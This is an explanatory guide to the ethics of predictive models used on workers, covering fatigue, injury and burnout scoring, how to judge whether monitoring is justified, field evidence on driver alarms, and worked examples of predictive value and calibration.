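# Ethical Guidelines for Using Predictive Models on Workers

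## How predictive models are used on workers

A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning system that estimates something unknown about a person from data about that person and others. Employers use these models to estimate which workers are tired, stressed, likely to get hurt or likely to perform badly. The models usually depend on monitoring, which is the continuous or repeated collection of data about workers' bodies, behaviour or output. Monitoring is not itself prediction. A time clock only records hours, but a model can use those hours to infer that a worker is "probably exhausted", a conclusion the worker never stated and might well dispute.

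### From records to a flag

The records can be almost anything an employer can collect: hours and rosters, results of health examinations, heart rate from a wristband, camera footage, keystrokes, recorded speech. A developer turns them into numbers and also needs past cases with known answers, called labels. In training, software adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then takes a new worker's record and produces a score, often a probability between 0 and 1. Someone picks a threshold, and every worker whose score passes it gets a flag.

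A toy fatigue model with invented numbers shows how a score leads to a flag. Let z = −4 + 0.15 × (hours awake) + 0.5 × (night shifts in a row), and let the score be 1 / (1 + e^−z), which converts any z to a number between 0 and 1. A nurse who has been awake for 16 hours and is on a third night shift gets z = −0.1 and a score of about 0.48. A colleague who has been awake for six hours and is on a first night shift gets z = −2.6 and a score of about 0.07. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the nurse, while a threshold of 0.5 would flag neither of them. The right threshold can't be derived from the formula. A lower one flags more of the people who are exhausted, but also more of those who are fine.

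The labels need at least as much scrutiny as the formula. In a fatigue model, the label might be a questionnaire answer, a supervisor's note or a recorded crash, and the model learns to predict whichever of these the developer had. If the labels are supervisors' notes and supervisors tended to write up people they disliked, the model will learn that bias.

For pictures and sound, developers mostly have a neural network, a model with a very large number of adjustable weights, learn from labelled examples which patterns matter, rather than choosing the inputs by hand. This is now the usual approach in safety research. Armenteros-Cosme, Arias-González and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Occupational Risk Prevention*, reviewed 61 studies published since 2019 and found that more than 40% relied on camera images. Nobody can tell from the model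 itself why it raised a flag, whereas the two-line formula above shows the reason directly.

### Measuring, screening and forecasting

People in this field use "prediction" for three different tasks, which causes a good deal of confusion. Fatigue is again a convenient example.

A camera that tracks how long a driver's eyelids stay closed measures a current state, and anyone watching the footage can check the reading within seconds. A model that searches months of sleep and heart-rate data for drivers who may have an undiagnosed sleep disorder is screening for a present condition. The condition can't be seen directly, so a flag means little until a doctor has examined the driver. A model that uses next week's roster to estimate who will be dangerously tired on Thursday is forecasting a state that doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to examine. If the employer changes the roster because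 of the forecast, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

Evidence that a product does one task well does not show that it can do another. A device can measure eyelid closure accurately and still be useless for predicting who will crash next month. A buyer who hears that a product "predicts fatigue" should ask which of the three tasks it does, because what would count as proof and what an employer could reasonably do with a flag both depend on the answer.

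### The main uses

Commercial fatigue systems mostly measure fatigue as it happens. Seeing Machines, an Australian company, sells one called Guardian for trucks and buses. A camera in the cab follows the driver's eyes and head, and an alarm sounds and the seat vibrates when the driver seems to be nodding off.

Injury prevention has the largest research literature, most of it about construction, mining and manufacturing. One system that Armenteros-Cosme and colleagues describe uses a camera to detect hands coming close to an industrial shredder and triggers a safety mechanism to prevent an accident. Others check whether workers on a building site are wearing helmets, analyse posture for strain on muscles and joints, or map the vibration that farm machinery passes to its operators. A few try to predict falls from video. But much of this work detects hazards that are already present, and the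 shredder system does not need to identify the worker, which makes it ethically very different from a score kept on a named person. Armenteros-Cosme and colleagues also say that methods vary so much that studies are hard to compare or repeat.

Stress and burnout are harder to detect because cameras can't record them directly. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis trained models to screen trainee doctors for burnout. The models used activity logs from electronic health records, which show when a doctor opens a chart or writes a note, to predict the doctors' own answers to a burnout questionnaire.

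Emotion systems are used to detect passing emotional states. Cogito, a Boston company, built call-centre software that analyses the sound of a conversation and prompts the agent on screen, for instance when the agent is talking too fast or the customer seems upset. The software can measure how fast someone is speaking, but it has to infer distress.

Performance systems often start with simple counts. In a 2018 letter, a lawyer for Amazon described a warehouse system that tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, although supervisors could override it. A count of parcels becomes a prediction when the employer treats this month's count as a sign of how the worker will do next month, and employers using such systems can easily do this without noticing.

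### How common this is

The most recent figures on employers come from a Flash Eurobarometer published in October 2026, a European Commission opinion survey of small and medium-sized enterprises and "mid-caps" (companies one size up) in the EU. It asked about AI together with algorithmic management, meaning digital systems that help managers organise staff or decide about tasks, schedules, performance and staffing. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of these companies use such tools and another 21% plan to.

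The most relevant figure is the 36% that use AI tools to monitor performance and productivity, but sources disagree on which companies it covers. EUbusiness reports it as a share of all the companies interviewed, while The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports it as a share of the companies that already use the tools. The second reading is almost certainly correct, because the same list puts customer service at 47%, and only 42% of all companies use the tools for any purpose. About 15% of all surveyed companies (0.36 × 0.42) therefore monitor performance this way. Some of them may not use predictive models, since many monitoring tools only record activity. The survey also leaves out the largest employers, who I would guess use more of this technology.

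Of these companies, 90% report that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions are fully automated. These figures come from managers' own descriptions, and a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it would also count as a person making the decision. Nearly half (49%) do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff.

In a 2024 survey of working conditions used in Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% said one allocates their tasks, and 10% said one sets their working hours. Finance, information and communications, and transport had the highest rates. Employees can only report the monitoring they know about, so the true shares may be higher. Monitoring is common among people who find work through online platforms. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic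 control shapes platform work* (2026) cites a survey in which three-quarters of these workers reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications, and half reported surveillance of their screens. These figures are separate from the share of EU workers who use AI tools themselves, which the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) puts at 30%.

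In the Eurofound analysis, employees under algorithmic performance monitoring report more job strain. In jobs that are already strained, monitoring is associated with more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family than would be expected from either factor alone. The extra effect is small, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether monitoring wears people out or employers tend to monitor jobs that were already hard. Still, collecting data on workers to detect burnout may make it worse.

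### Who is involved, and what they want

The employer buys the system and decides what happens to a flagged worker. Its motives are usually mixed. It can use the same fatigue score to send a driver home to sleep or to help build a case for dismissal.

Vendors want to keep the workings of their products secret, which makes it hard for employers to check what they have bought. The CDC, the US public health agency, notes in a summary of workplace AI risks that verifying a system independently would be technically burdensome for employers, workers and safety specialists, and that auditors may find that parts of it are trade secrets. When something goes wrong, the employer and vendor can each blame the other. To prevent this, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that employers should remain responsible for software they buy, and that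 vendors should also be held responsible for flawed systems.

Many workplaces also have an occupational health service, whose doctors and nurses look after workers' health and owe them confidentiality even when the employer pays. Their position was difficult long before burnout models existed. The International Commission on Occupational Health, a professional body, wrote a separate code of ethics for them, citing their "complex and sometimes competing responsibilities" towards workers, employers and others as a reason. The *International Code of Ethics for Occupational Health Professionals* (2002), which first appeared in 1992, requires full professional independence and makes the confidentiality of health data a duty.

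Insurers that cover work injuries share the worker's interest in preventing them. After an injury, their interests may conflict. For example, data suggesting that the worker was tired from a second job could help the insurer contest the claim.

Worker representatives (unions, works councils or elected safety delegates) want a say before an employer installs a system. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers shortly before installation gives them no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms is a small sample, but the result is evidence against the assumption that consultation must reduce output. Representatives and individual workers can disagree. For example, a driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel may want a cab camera that the union opposes.

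The wider public seems to object less to the technology than to its unregulated use. In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), 62% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, while 82% supported rules to protect workers' privacy and 72% limits on automated monitoring.

### The principles, and how old they are

According to the CDC summary, most ethical guidelines for workplace AI share four principles. Autonomy means that workers make their own decisions and an AI system does not control them. Privacy covers workers' control over their personal data and their right to know how the employer uses it. Freedom from bias rules out discriminatory outcomes, whether they harm workers directly or indirectly. Transparency and accountability require that workers can understand what the system does and that someone identifiable is responsible for any harm,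 even when the mathematics is hard to interpret.

Few people object to these ethical principles, but they conflict when employers apply them. To test whether a model treats disabled workers fairly, an employer needs to know who is disabled, but protecting privacy means not collecting that kind of information. Explaining to a line manager why a model flagged a worker may disclose the worker's illness. The CDC summary acknowledges that many existing guidelines are general and lack detailed methods, and it suggests tailoring them more closely to particular industries.

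A framework for wearable sensors from NIOSH, the CDC's institute for occupational safety and health, comes closer to a usable procedure. In *Wearable Sensors*, Morley, DeBord and Hoover say that any monitoring programme should benefit society and use the least intrusive means that will do the job, and that its planners should anticipate possible harms and avoid or minimise them. They also list values to weigh, including informed consent, the worker's control over information, fairness, and the employer's legitimate interest in security, productivity and reputation. They insist that consent must be voluntary but leave open whether taking or keeping a job implies agreement to the monitoring.

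Morley and colleagues trace their questions to a 2000 discussion of genetic monitoring at work, in which Schulte and DeBord asked what the goals of a programme were, how workers would learn their results, how the employer would use the data and whether anyone would seek informed consent. Soskolne, Lemen and colleagues (2011) raise a similar worry in *Ethical Issues*, part of the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational health. They discuss biomarkers, biological measurements that can reveal that a worker is unusually susceptible to some hazard. They call it a thorny question whether a healthy person with a high-risk result keeps the right to do the job, and note that the professional codes of the time had no answer.

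Susceptibility tests are an older form of the problem raised by injury forecasts. Both assess the risk to a worker who has not yet been harmed, and with either, an employer may be tempted to remove the worker and leave the hazard in place. The ICOH code instead makes preventing work-related disease and injury the central purpose of the profession. Under the code, practitioners should use validated methods of risk evaluation and help workers get and keep jobs despite health problems.

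A genetic test needed a sample and a laboratory, and usually involved a professional with duties of confidentiality. An employer can now run a predictive model every night on records it already holds, and the people who operate the model may be personnel managers and software engineers who have never heard of the ICOH code and do not think of themselves as practising occupational health.

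## Deciding whether a model is justified

Because models cost little to run, employers can easily start using one before they have a reason to. The test for whether to use a model has four steps. The employer states a purpose, shows that the model serves it, checks that nothing less intrusive would achieve it, and asks whether the benefit outweighs the burden on workers. Following this order saves work, because the employer can stop as soon as the model fails a step. For example, an employer that can remove a workplace hazard instead of monitoring workers for it doesn't have to estimate how much stress the monitoring would cause.

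### The four steps

The purpose should be narrow enough that someone can later check whether the model achieved it, such as "fewer drivers falling asleep on the overnight route" rather than "employee wellbeing". In *The internet of things deployed for occupational health and safety purposes*, El Bouchikhi, Weerts and Clavien (2024) asked 24 people in Switzerland about three fictional sensor schemes. The participants had used, developed or studied such devices, and included managers, occupational health staff and an advocate for employees. They wanted employers to identify a clear health need before installing anything, though many doubted this was easy. Twenty raised the problem of unclear goals. An employer that also wants to compare drivers' productivity with its fatigue data has a second purpose, which needs its own justification.

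Accuracy alone does not show that a model serves its purpose. Nordqvist (2026), in *Workplace wearables*, points out that a sensor may classify a bending movement correctly even though nobody has shown that it reduces back injuries. Someone must also act on the prediction, and the action must work. Suppose a fatigue model catches 70% of the shifts that would end in an accident, supervisors act on half of those flags, and acting prevents the accident 40% of the time. The programme then prevents 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14% of accidents. A model that caught every such shift would raise this to 20%. With the same model, enough relief drivers to let supervisors act on every flag would raise it to 28%. These figures are invented, but an employer should be able to supply its own.

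Employers should reject many proposed models because something less intrusive would do. The NIOSH framework for wearable sensors calls for the least intrusive means, and Nordqvist reports that the UK data protection regulator tells employers to justify health monitoring as necessary and proportionate, in guidance now under review after a change in the law. Sometimes an employer can use statistics without scoring individual workers. *Exploring Human–AI Dynamics in Enhancing Workplace Health and Safety* (Fiegler-Rudol, Lau and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 articles, describes researchers who used software to group similar accident records and so find the most dangerous operations on construction sites and landfills. An employer that does this gets a list of tasks to fix.

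The last step is to weigh the model's benefits against the burden of monitoring. Everyone monitored bears some of that burden, including the large majority who were never going to have an accident, and it is easy to overlook them by counting only the people the model helps. The decision also depends on who would get hurt, because a truck driver who falls asleep can kill people in other cars, who have no say in how the haulier runs its fleet. An office worker who sits badly mostly risks their own back, and so has a stronger claim to be left alone.

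### Removing the hazard first

The hierarchy of controls is workplace safety's version of the rule about intrusion. *Wearable sensors for respiratory protection in occupational settings* (Devkota and Sharma, 2026) lists its five levels: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and, as the last line of defence, personal protective equipment. If paint in a workshop gives off harmful vapour, the owner can stop painting the part (elimination), switch to a water-based paint (substitution), install an extraction hood (an engineering control), limit each worker's hours in the room (an administrative control) or hand out respirators (personal protective equipment). The upper levels protect everyone, including workers who are new or distracted, because they don't depend on people doing the right thing on every shift, as the lower levels do.

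A fatigue score for a named worker usually belongs near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, with the administrative controls, because it can only lead to a break, a changed roster or a conversation. The level depends on what the system does rather than the technology it uses, so a camera that stops a shredder when a hand comes close is an engineering control even if it relies on machine learning.

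Individual readings can also reveal a shared cause. Nordqvist gives the example of a posture-monitoring system that the EU's workplace safety agency has documented. If many employees bend awkwardly at the same workstation, repeatedly warning each of them may not fix the underlying problem, and the employer should redesign the workstation. After that, the case for continued monitoring is much weaker.

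A predictive model can be unnecessary when a company can act directly on its main predictor. Suppose a company has 200 employees, 50 of whom worked more than 20 hours of overtime last month. In an anonymous survey, 15 of those 50 (30%) report exhaustion, as do 15 of the other 150 (10%). A developer trains a fatigue model and finds that past overtime is the main predictor. If the model flags the 50, it will be right about 15 of them and wrong about 35, and it will miss the 15 exhausted workers outside that group. The obvious help for the flagged workers is less overtime, which the company could offer to all 50 without scoring anyone. If overtime causes the whole difference between the two groups, this would lower the exhaustion rate among the 50 to 10% and prevent 10 of the company's 30 cases.

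Long hours may predict exhaustion without causing it. Perhaps understaffed departments produce both. A cap on overtime without new hires would then squeeze the same work into fewer hours and could make people more tired. Employees who rely on overtime pay would also lose income. The company can test the cap by introducing it in a few departments, hiring people to cover the hours, and repeating the anonymous survey both there and in the departments without a cap. It can do this with payroll totals and anonymous answers.

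### Hazards that remain

Employers cannot remove every hazard, because some freight has to move at night and hospitals never close. Workers on the same roster also differ in how tired they are. One driver may have slept for eight hours, while another has a newborn or an undiagnosed sleep disorder. A rule strict enough to protect the second driver would needlessly keep the first off the road, and a looser rule would let both drive. This is the best argument for predicting fatigue in individuals, and some evidence supports it.

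The review *Sleep, time, and space*, on fatigue in pilots, truck drivers and astronauts, includes a US study by Mollicone and colleagues of 106 truck drivers. They estimated each driver's fatigue from sleep patterns recorded by a motion sensor and compared the estimates with hard braking. Each extra point on the fatigue scale was associated with 7.8% more hard braking, even after allowing for the time of day. The median driving hour scored 5.9, and the worst 5% of hours scored 12.8 or more. If this increase compounds with each point, hard braking was about 1.7 times as frequent at 12.8 as at the median (1.078 to the power of 6.9).

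The same study shows how modest the gain can be. Hours at or above the median made up half of all driving and contained 58% of the hard-braking events, compared with the 50% expected from picking half the hours at random. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns hard braking rather than crashes. The method also requires drivers to let someone record their sleep, which mostly happens outside working hours.

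The argument from individual differences holds only for the risk that remains after the employer has done what it can for everyone. A haulier that has to run trucks at night can still shorten the runs, schedule a stop before the most dangerous hours or send a second driver. These measures cost money, which is a legitimate consideration. An employer that prefers monitoring because it is cheaper should say so and show the figures, rather than claim that the hazard is unavoidable.

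### Whether these systems prevent injuries

The broadest recent evidence is a review by Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues (2026), *Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health*, which covered 60 studies of body-worn sensors, smart protective equipment and exoskeletons (wearable frames that take some of the load off muscles). Studies reported that the devices detected awkward postures, fatigue, heat stress and falls with high accuracy, and several found that exoskeletons or smart garments reduced muscle effort or heat load. But most of the evaluations took place under controlled conditions or over short periods, and Mendes and colleagues found no consistent evidence of a sustained reduction in accidents. They rated a substantial share of the studies as high quality, although their seven criteria covered such things as clear aims, suitable methods and relevance, and none specifically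 required a comparison group or a count of injuries.

Small studies can't show whether wearables prevent injuries, because injuries are too rare for such studies to detect a change. Suppose 3 in 100 workers get hurt each year and a device prevents a quarter of those injuries, which would be an excellent result. A year-long trial would need about 7,000 workers with the device and 7,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. An employer can learn almost nothing about injuries from a laboratory study with a few dozen volunteers, whatever its result.

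Driver alarms have better field evidence, because drowsiness and risky driving are much more common than crashes. Between 2011 and 2015, an Australian freight company used a camera system in its trucks in three phases. In the first, the cameras recorded silently, and staff at the vendor's monitoring centre confirmed fatigue events (eyes closed for at least 1.5 seconds) on 3.74% of trips. Once the system sounded an alarm and vibrated the seat, the rate of events per hour driven fell by 66%. In the last phase, the centre also notified the company, which could tell the driver to take a break or send a replacement, and the rate fell to 94% below its original level. *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016) reports a similar reduction of 93% in a five-month study of 49 trucks at three South African companies.

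These are very large effects, and there are reasons to discount them. The Australian study compared one period with another and had no control group. The company already had a strong safety programme and introduced new information on fatigue and health at about the time the recording began, so another haulier might see less improvement. The study used the alarm system itself to measure eyelid closure and did not count crashes. Some sunglasses block the infrared light that the camera uses, so a driver who disliked the alarm could wear them to reduce the number of closures recorded without being any less tired. It is unknown whether any driver did this.

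*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) tested a related system more strictly. The study followed 315 vehicles at two US companies for about two years and included a control group. In one phase, a light in the cab flashed after harsh braking or swerving. In another, supervisors also reviewed video of risky driving with the driver and coached them. Coaching plus lights reduced the odds of risky driving (the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 48% relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 67%. For lights alone, the estimate was a 14% reduction, but the interval ran from a 49% reduction to a 43% increase, so the trial doesn't show whether the lights had any effect.

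Even this trial measured behaviour, not injuries. The vendor was concerned about liability and did not score collisions, so the analysis leaves them out. Drivers may also learn to "drive softer", which triggers fewer recordings, while still using their phones. The closest evidence on accidents that Bell and colleagues cite is a pilot by Lisk and colleagues in 37 commercial vehicles. Incidents were 60% lower and crash costs 86% lower in the three years after monitoring with coaching than in the three years before. The pilot had no control group and did not report whether the number of vehicles or miles had changed.

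In both the Australian fleet and the NIOSH trial, the largest improvement came when a manager got involved. This requires sending data out of the cab, which makes the system more intrusive. In the Australian fleet, for every 1,000 fatigue events in the silent phase, about 340 remained with the alarm alone and about 60 when the company was also notified. An employer that wants the notifications has to justify them by the additional reduction of about 280 events, since the alarm alone achieves the rest.

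### What monitoring does to workers

According to California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026), 56% of electronically monitored US workers feel stressed at work, compared with 40% of those who are not monitored. This correlation doesn't show that monitoring causes stress, since the monitored jobs may have been more stressful to begin with.

European surveys have the same weakness but give more detail. Eurofound found that in strained jobs, performance monitoring was associated with lower engagement as well as the exhaustion mentioned earlier. Automated task allocation neither eased nor worsened the effects of job strain, and automated scheduling eased them a little, although that result was only marginally significant. If the pattern is causal, performance monitoring harms workers more than automated task allocation or scheduling does.

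The kind of data may matter as well. In a European Commission working paper, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) distinguish tracking workers' bodies and movements from tracking their digital activity. Physical monitoring was consistently associated with poorer working conditions, while the associations for digital monitoring were modest or absent. Although this is only a correlation, it is a concern for safety models, since posture sensors, wristbands and cab cameras all track bodies.

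Employers often expect monitoring to improve performance, which would count in favor of using it. California Labor Lab says nobody has found such an improvement, but it cites only a paper on the psychological safety of remote workers, which is weak support for a claim about work in general. The coaching trial is a counterexample if safe driving counts as performance. The more defensible conclusion is that an employer shouldn't assume a gain in output that it hasn't measured.

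Fiegler-Rudol and colleagues found few studies that followed workers beyond a short pilot to see lasting effects on stress, mental health or acceptance of the technology. There is, however, a large body of argument about what could go wrong. El Bouchikhi, Weerts and Clavien collected it in *Behind the good of digital tools for occupational safety and health* (2024), a companion to their interviews. They found 1,495 papers on connected sensors and related technology at work and selected 61 that discussed ethical issues relevant to safety and health.

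Several of the harms the review describes would cancel the safety benefit. Workers who rely on a device to warn them may get worse at noticing danger. Others may take extra risks to get around a device they find intrusive. An employer may respond to safer conditions by demanding faster work. It may also believe it has done its duty by installing sensors, and drop other prevention measures. That would reverse the hierarchy of controls, because the hazard stays and the worker becomes responsible for reacting to the alerts. The review also describes taxi companies that installed sensors to detect speeding, long hours and fatigue, and notes that an employer can use the same readings to find and fire poor drivers.

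A scoping review identifies the problems scholars worry about but does not measure how often those problems occur. Few of the 61 papers dealt mainly with the ethics of safety sensors, so the reviewers often had to adapt general points about workplace technology. The review is most useful as a list of problems to check for during a trial.

Evidence on trust is weaker still. In the Swiss interviews, participants warned that surveillance could damage trust between employees and employers, and they were particularly suspicious of sharing health data with personnel departments. Their answers varied a great deal with the device:

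| Fictional scheme | Would introduce it as head of the company | Would favour it as an employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chair that tracks posture | 18 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Watch that counts steps | 18 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Computer that analyses sound to detect stress | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

Most participants were managers or specialists, and only two took part as employees who had used such devices. El Bouchikhi and colleagues warn against generalising from the numbers. Still, support for the posture chair fell by five people when the same participants imagined sitting in it, which suggests that managers should not rely on their own reactions to judge the burden on staff.

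### Deciding on weak evidence

Neither the benefits nor the harms of these models are well measured. El Bouchikhi and colleagues conclude from the literature that there is often too little good evidence to judge whether a device is proportionate, and that employers readily accept vendors' white papers. Until there is better evidence, the employer should bear the risk of being wrong, because it chooses the system and controls most of the data needed to evaluate it, while workers are rarely free to refuse.

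If employers could use only devices already proven to reduce injuries, each device would need a trial with thousands of workers, and some that save lives would never get one. A reasonable compromise is to require more evidence as the intrusion increases. For an alarm that stays in the cab and stores nothing, it may be enough to show that it detects closed eyes reliably and that drivers respond. For a system that sends named alerts to a dispatcher, there should also be evidence that the dispatcher's involvement prevents harm that the alarm alone would not. For a nightly burnout score drawn from months of records, the employer should have evidence that flagged workers end up better off than similar workers who were not scored.

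A pilot can supply some of this evidence if the employer decides in advance what would count as failure. The employer should compare sites with and without the system, track near misses or another outcome common enough to measure, and anonymously survey workers at both kinds of site about stress and trust. Counting alerts is not enough because, as Nordqvist notes, a rising number could mean more danger or just a more sensitive device. The pilot also needs an end date. El Bouchikhi and colleagues describe the risk that devices brought in during an emergency, such as those for contact tracing in the pandemic, stay in use without a proper review. The simplest protection is to switch the system off on the end date unless the results justify keeping it.

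## Checking how well the model predicts

A false alarm can harm a worker. It may lead an employer to cancel a driver's night run, which costs the driver money, or to start asking a clerk about sleep and mood for no good reason. A missed case does harm too, because a supervisor who sees no flag may stop looking for problems. An employer that could have tested the model but didn't can't blame the software for either mistake, so acting on an untested prediction is an ethical failure in itself, even when the employer means well.

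Supervisors also guess who is tired, and nobody tests their guesses. A mediocre model may well do better. But a model repeats the same mistake at every site, its scores look objective, and a worker can't argue with it on the spot as they could with a supervisor. How accurate the model has to be depends on what the employer does when it flags someone. A model whose flags are wrong half the time may be good enough for offering a voluntary talk with a nurse, but not for taking away someone's overtime.

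### A fatigue model, count by count

*Explainable Machine Learning for Concurrent Screening of Elevated Work-Related Fatigue* (Wang and Chen, 2026) includes enough detail for readers to redo the calculations. The study covered 314 full-time employees of an electronics manufacturer in northern Taiwan. The model's inputs were working hours, up to seven months of overtime, results of the annual health examination, job details, and employees' own reports of sleep, exercise, smoking and drinking. The label came from five questions about work-related fatigue. The 78 employees (24.8%) who scored in the top quarter counted as having elevated fatigue.

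That label marks the top quarter of any workforce, so the base rate is always 25%, however rested everyone is. It also means that the model estimates how employees would answer five questions, and an employer that can ask those questions in confidence may not need it. The model could still be useful between questionnaires, because hours and health results are already on file. Employees answered in the same month as their examination, so the model can screen for present fatigue but can't forecast it.

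Wang and Chen tried two methods. The better one, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees into a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.28, it sorted the employees like this:

| | Fatigued | Not fatigued | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 61 | 71 | 132 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 165 | 182 |
| Total | 78 | 236 | 314 |

The model flags 61 of the 78 fatigued people, a sensitivity of 78%, and leaves 165 of the 236 others unflagged, a specificity of 70%. The employer knows who was flagged but not who is fatigued, and so needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are fatigued. This is 61 / 132 = 46%, so more than half of the flags are wrong. The figure is also imprecise because the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 55%.

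Vendors often quote accuracy, the share of all workers the model classifies correctly. Here, accuracy is (61 + 165) / 314 = 72%. A rule that never flagged anyone would classify 236 of the 314 workers correctly, or 75%, but would find no fatigued workers.

A more useful summary is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen fatigued employee gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who isn't fatigued. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. This model reached 0.77, against 0.68 for logistic regression, the simpler method. Because the AUC measures how well the model ranks people and doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, an employer can't use it alone to work out how many flags will be right.

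Wang and Chen also set a second threshold, at 0.55, to create three priority tiers. In the low tier, 9.3% of 182 employees were fatigued, compared with 28.2% of 85 in the middle tier and 78.7% of 47 in the high tier. The middle tier's rate is close to that of the whole workforce, so knowing that an employee is in it barely helps predict whether they are fatigued. The high tier is much more informative, and on these data it identified fatigued employees better than the company's own warning line of 37 overtime hours in a month. The high tier contained 47 employees, of whom 37 were fatigued, while the warning line flagged 92, of whom 31 were fatigued.

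### What happens when the condition is rarer

Suppose another employer uses the lower threshold in a workforce of 1,000 where 5% are fatigued. Of the 50 fatigued workers, the model flags 0.78 × 50 = 39. Of the 950 others, it wrongly flags 0.30 × 950 = 285. So 39 of 324 flags are right, or 12%. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

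The higher threshold has a sensitivity of only 47% but a specificity of 96%, and it holds up better:

| Base rate | Flags that are right, threshold 0.28 | Flags that are right, threshold 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24.8% | 46% | 79% |
| 10% | 22% | 55% |
| 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% |

These figures hold only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not. If the base rate is lower because the employer counts only severe exhaustion, the cases may be easier to spot. If it is lower because the workplace is different, the model will probably do worse than the table shows.

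Real forecasts can involve much lower base rates than these. Japan requires workplaces with 50 or more employees to offer an annual stress questionnaire. Inoue, Nagata and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting mental health–related sick leave using stress check data*, used the answers to forecast which employees in a group of 14 companies would take at least a month of sick leave for mental health reasons within a year. They built the model on data from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 22,158 employees in 2024, of whom 57 (0.26%) took such leave. The AUC was 0.819, higher than in Taiwan. At one threshold, the model flagged 47 of the 57, with a specificity of 71%. But it also flagged about 6,450 people who didn't take leave, so only 0.7% of its flags were correct.

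In *Comment on “Predicting mental health–related sick leave using stress check data”*, Muroi and Doki (2026) objected that the summary stressed the AUC and that the threshold would flag about 29% of the workforce for follow-up. They suggest using such scores to set priorities and to guide light measures, such as self-monitoring tools or support for whole groups. Inoue and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, at which 1.3% of flags were correct and the model identified 11 of the 57. Japan's existing rule for identifying "high-stress" employees had a similar share of correct flags (1.2%) and identified 29, but it flagged nearly three times as many people. Whether the new model is an improvement depends on how many people the occupational health service can see.

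Iwasaki, Deguchi and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *Machine learning prediction of long-term sickness absence due to mental disorders*, which used 231,425 annual records of Japanese public servants. Only 0.53% of the records preceded a long absence, so predicting that nobody would be absent is 99.5% accurate. Their best model had an AUC of 0.81 but an average precision of 0.040. Average precision is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over the thresholds at which the model catches each additional case. Random guessing would score about 0.005, so the model did better than chance, but nearly all its flags would still be wrong.

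### Whether a score of 0.55 means 55%

A model is well calibrated if, among people with a score of 0.55, about 55% have the condition. Wang and Chen's model is not well calibrated, and they measured the mismatch by fitting a correction, which multiplies the log-odds of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.64 and adds 0.78. A score of 0.55 has log-odds of 0.20, which the correction raises to 1.11, a probability of 75%. A score of 0.10 becomes 6%. The scores are not extreme enough at either end, and a nurse who read 0.55 as roughly even odds would underestimate the risk. The correction is only approximate, since it implies that at least 32% of the middle tier should be fatigued, but the observed share was 28%.

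Poor calibration doesn't affect how the model ranks workers, and a developer can often repair it by refitting the correction on local data, as Inoue and colleagues did on their development data. But the repair works only while the base rate stays the same. A model tuned to a workforce where a quarter are fatigued will give scores that are far too high in a workforce where one in twenty is.

When a condition is rare, a model may score almost perfectly without predicting well. Inoue and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0026 for 2024. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for leave, 0 for none), so zero is perfect. A model that gave every employee a probability of zero would also have scored 0.0026 (57 / 22,158).

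Wang and Chen chose their thresholds, 0.28 and 0.55, using the same scores on which they then measured sensitivity and specificity, so the results may be higher than they would be for people outside this sample of 314. The sample was also small for a model with 25 parameters, since only 78 of the employees were fatigued. Wang and Chen calculate that a stable model would have needed about 1,000 to 3,400 people. They acknowledge these limits and warn against using the tiers in practice before someone has tested them elsewhere.

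### New people and new workplaces

A model can do well on its training data by memorising it, so developers test it on other cases. In internal validation, those cases come from the same source as the training data. Wang and Chen split the employees in their dataset into five groups, trained a model on four, scored the fifth, and rotated until every employee had a score from a model trained without their data. External validation uses cases from a different organisation or population. It is harder to arrange, but it comes much closer to showing a buyer how well the model would predict for their own workers.

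Internal tests also go wrong through leakage, when information about the test answers gets into training. This can happen when a model uses part of the answer as an input. Wang and Chen avoided the most obvious form of this by keeping the work-fatigue score out of their predictors. Leakage is also common with wristbands, which take many readings from each person. If a worker's readings are split between the training and test data, the model can learn to recognise the worker instead of the stress. Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026), in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, warn that this is easy to overlook and inflates the results.

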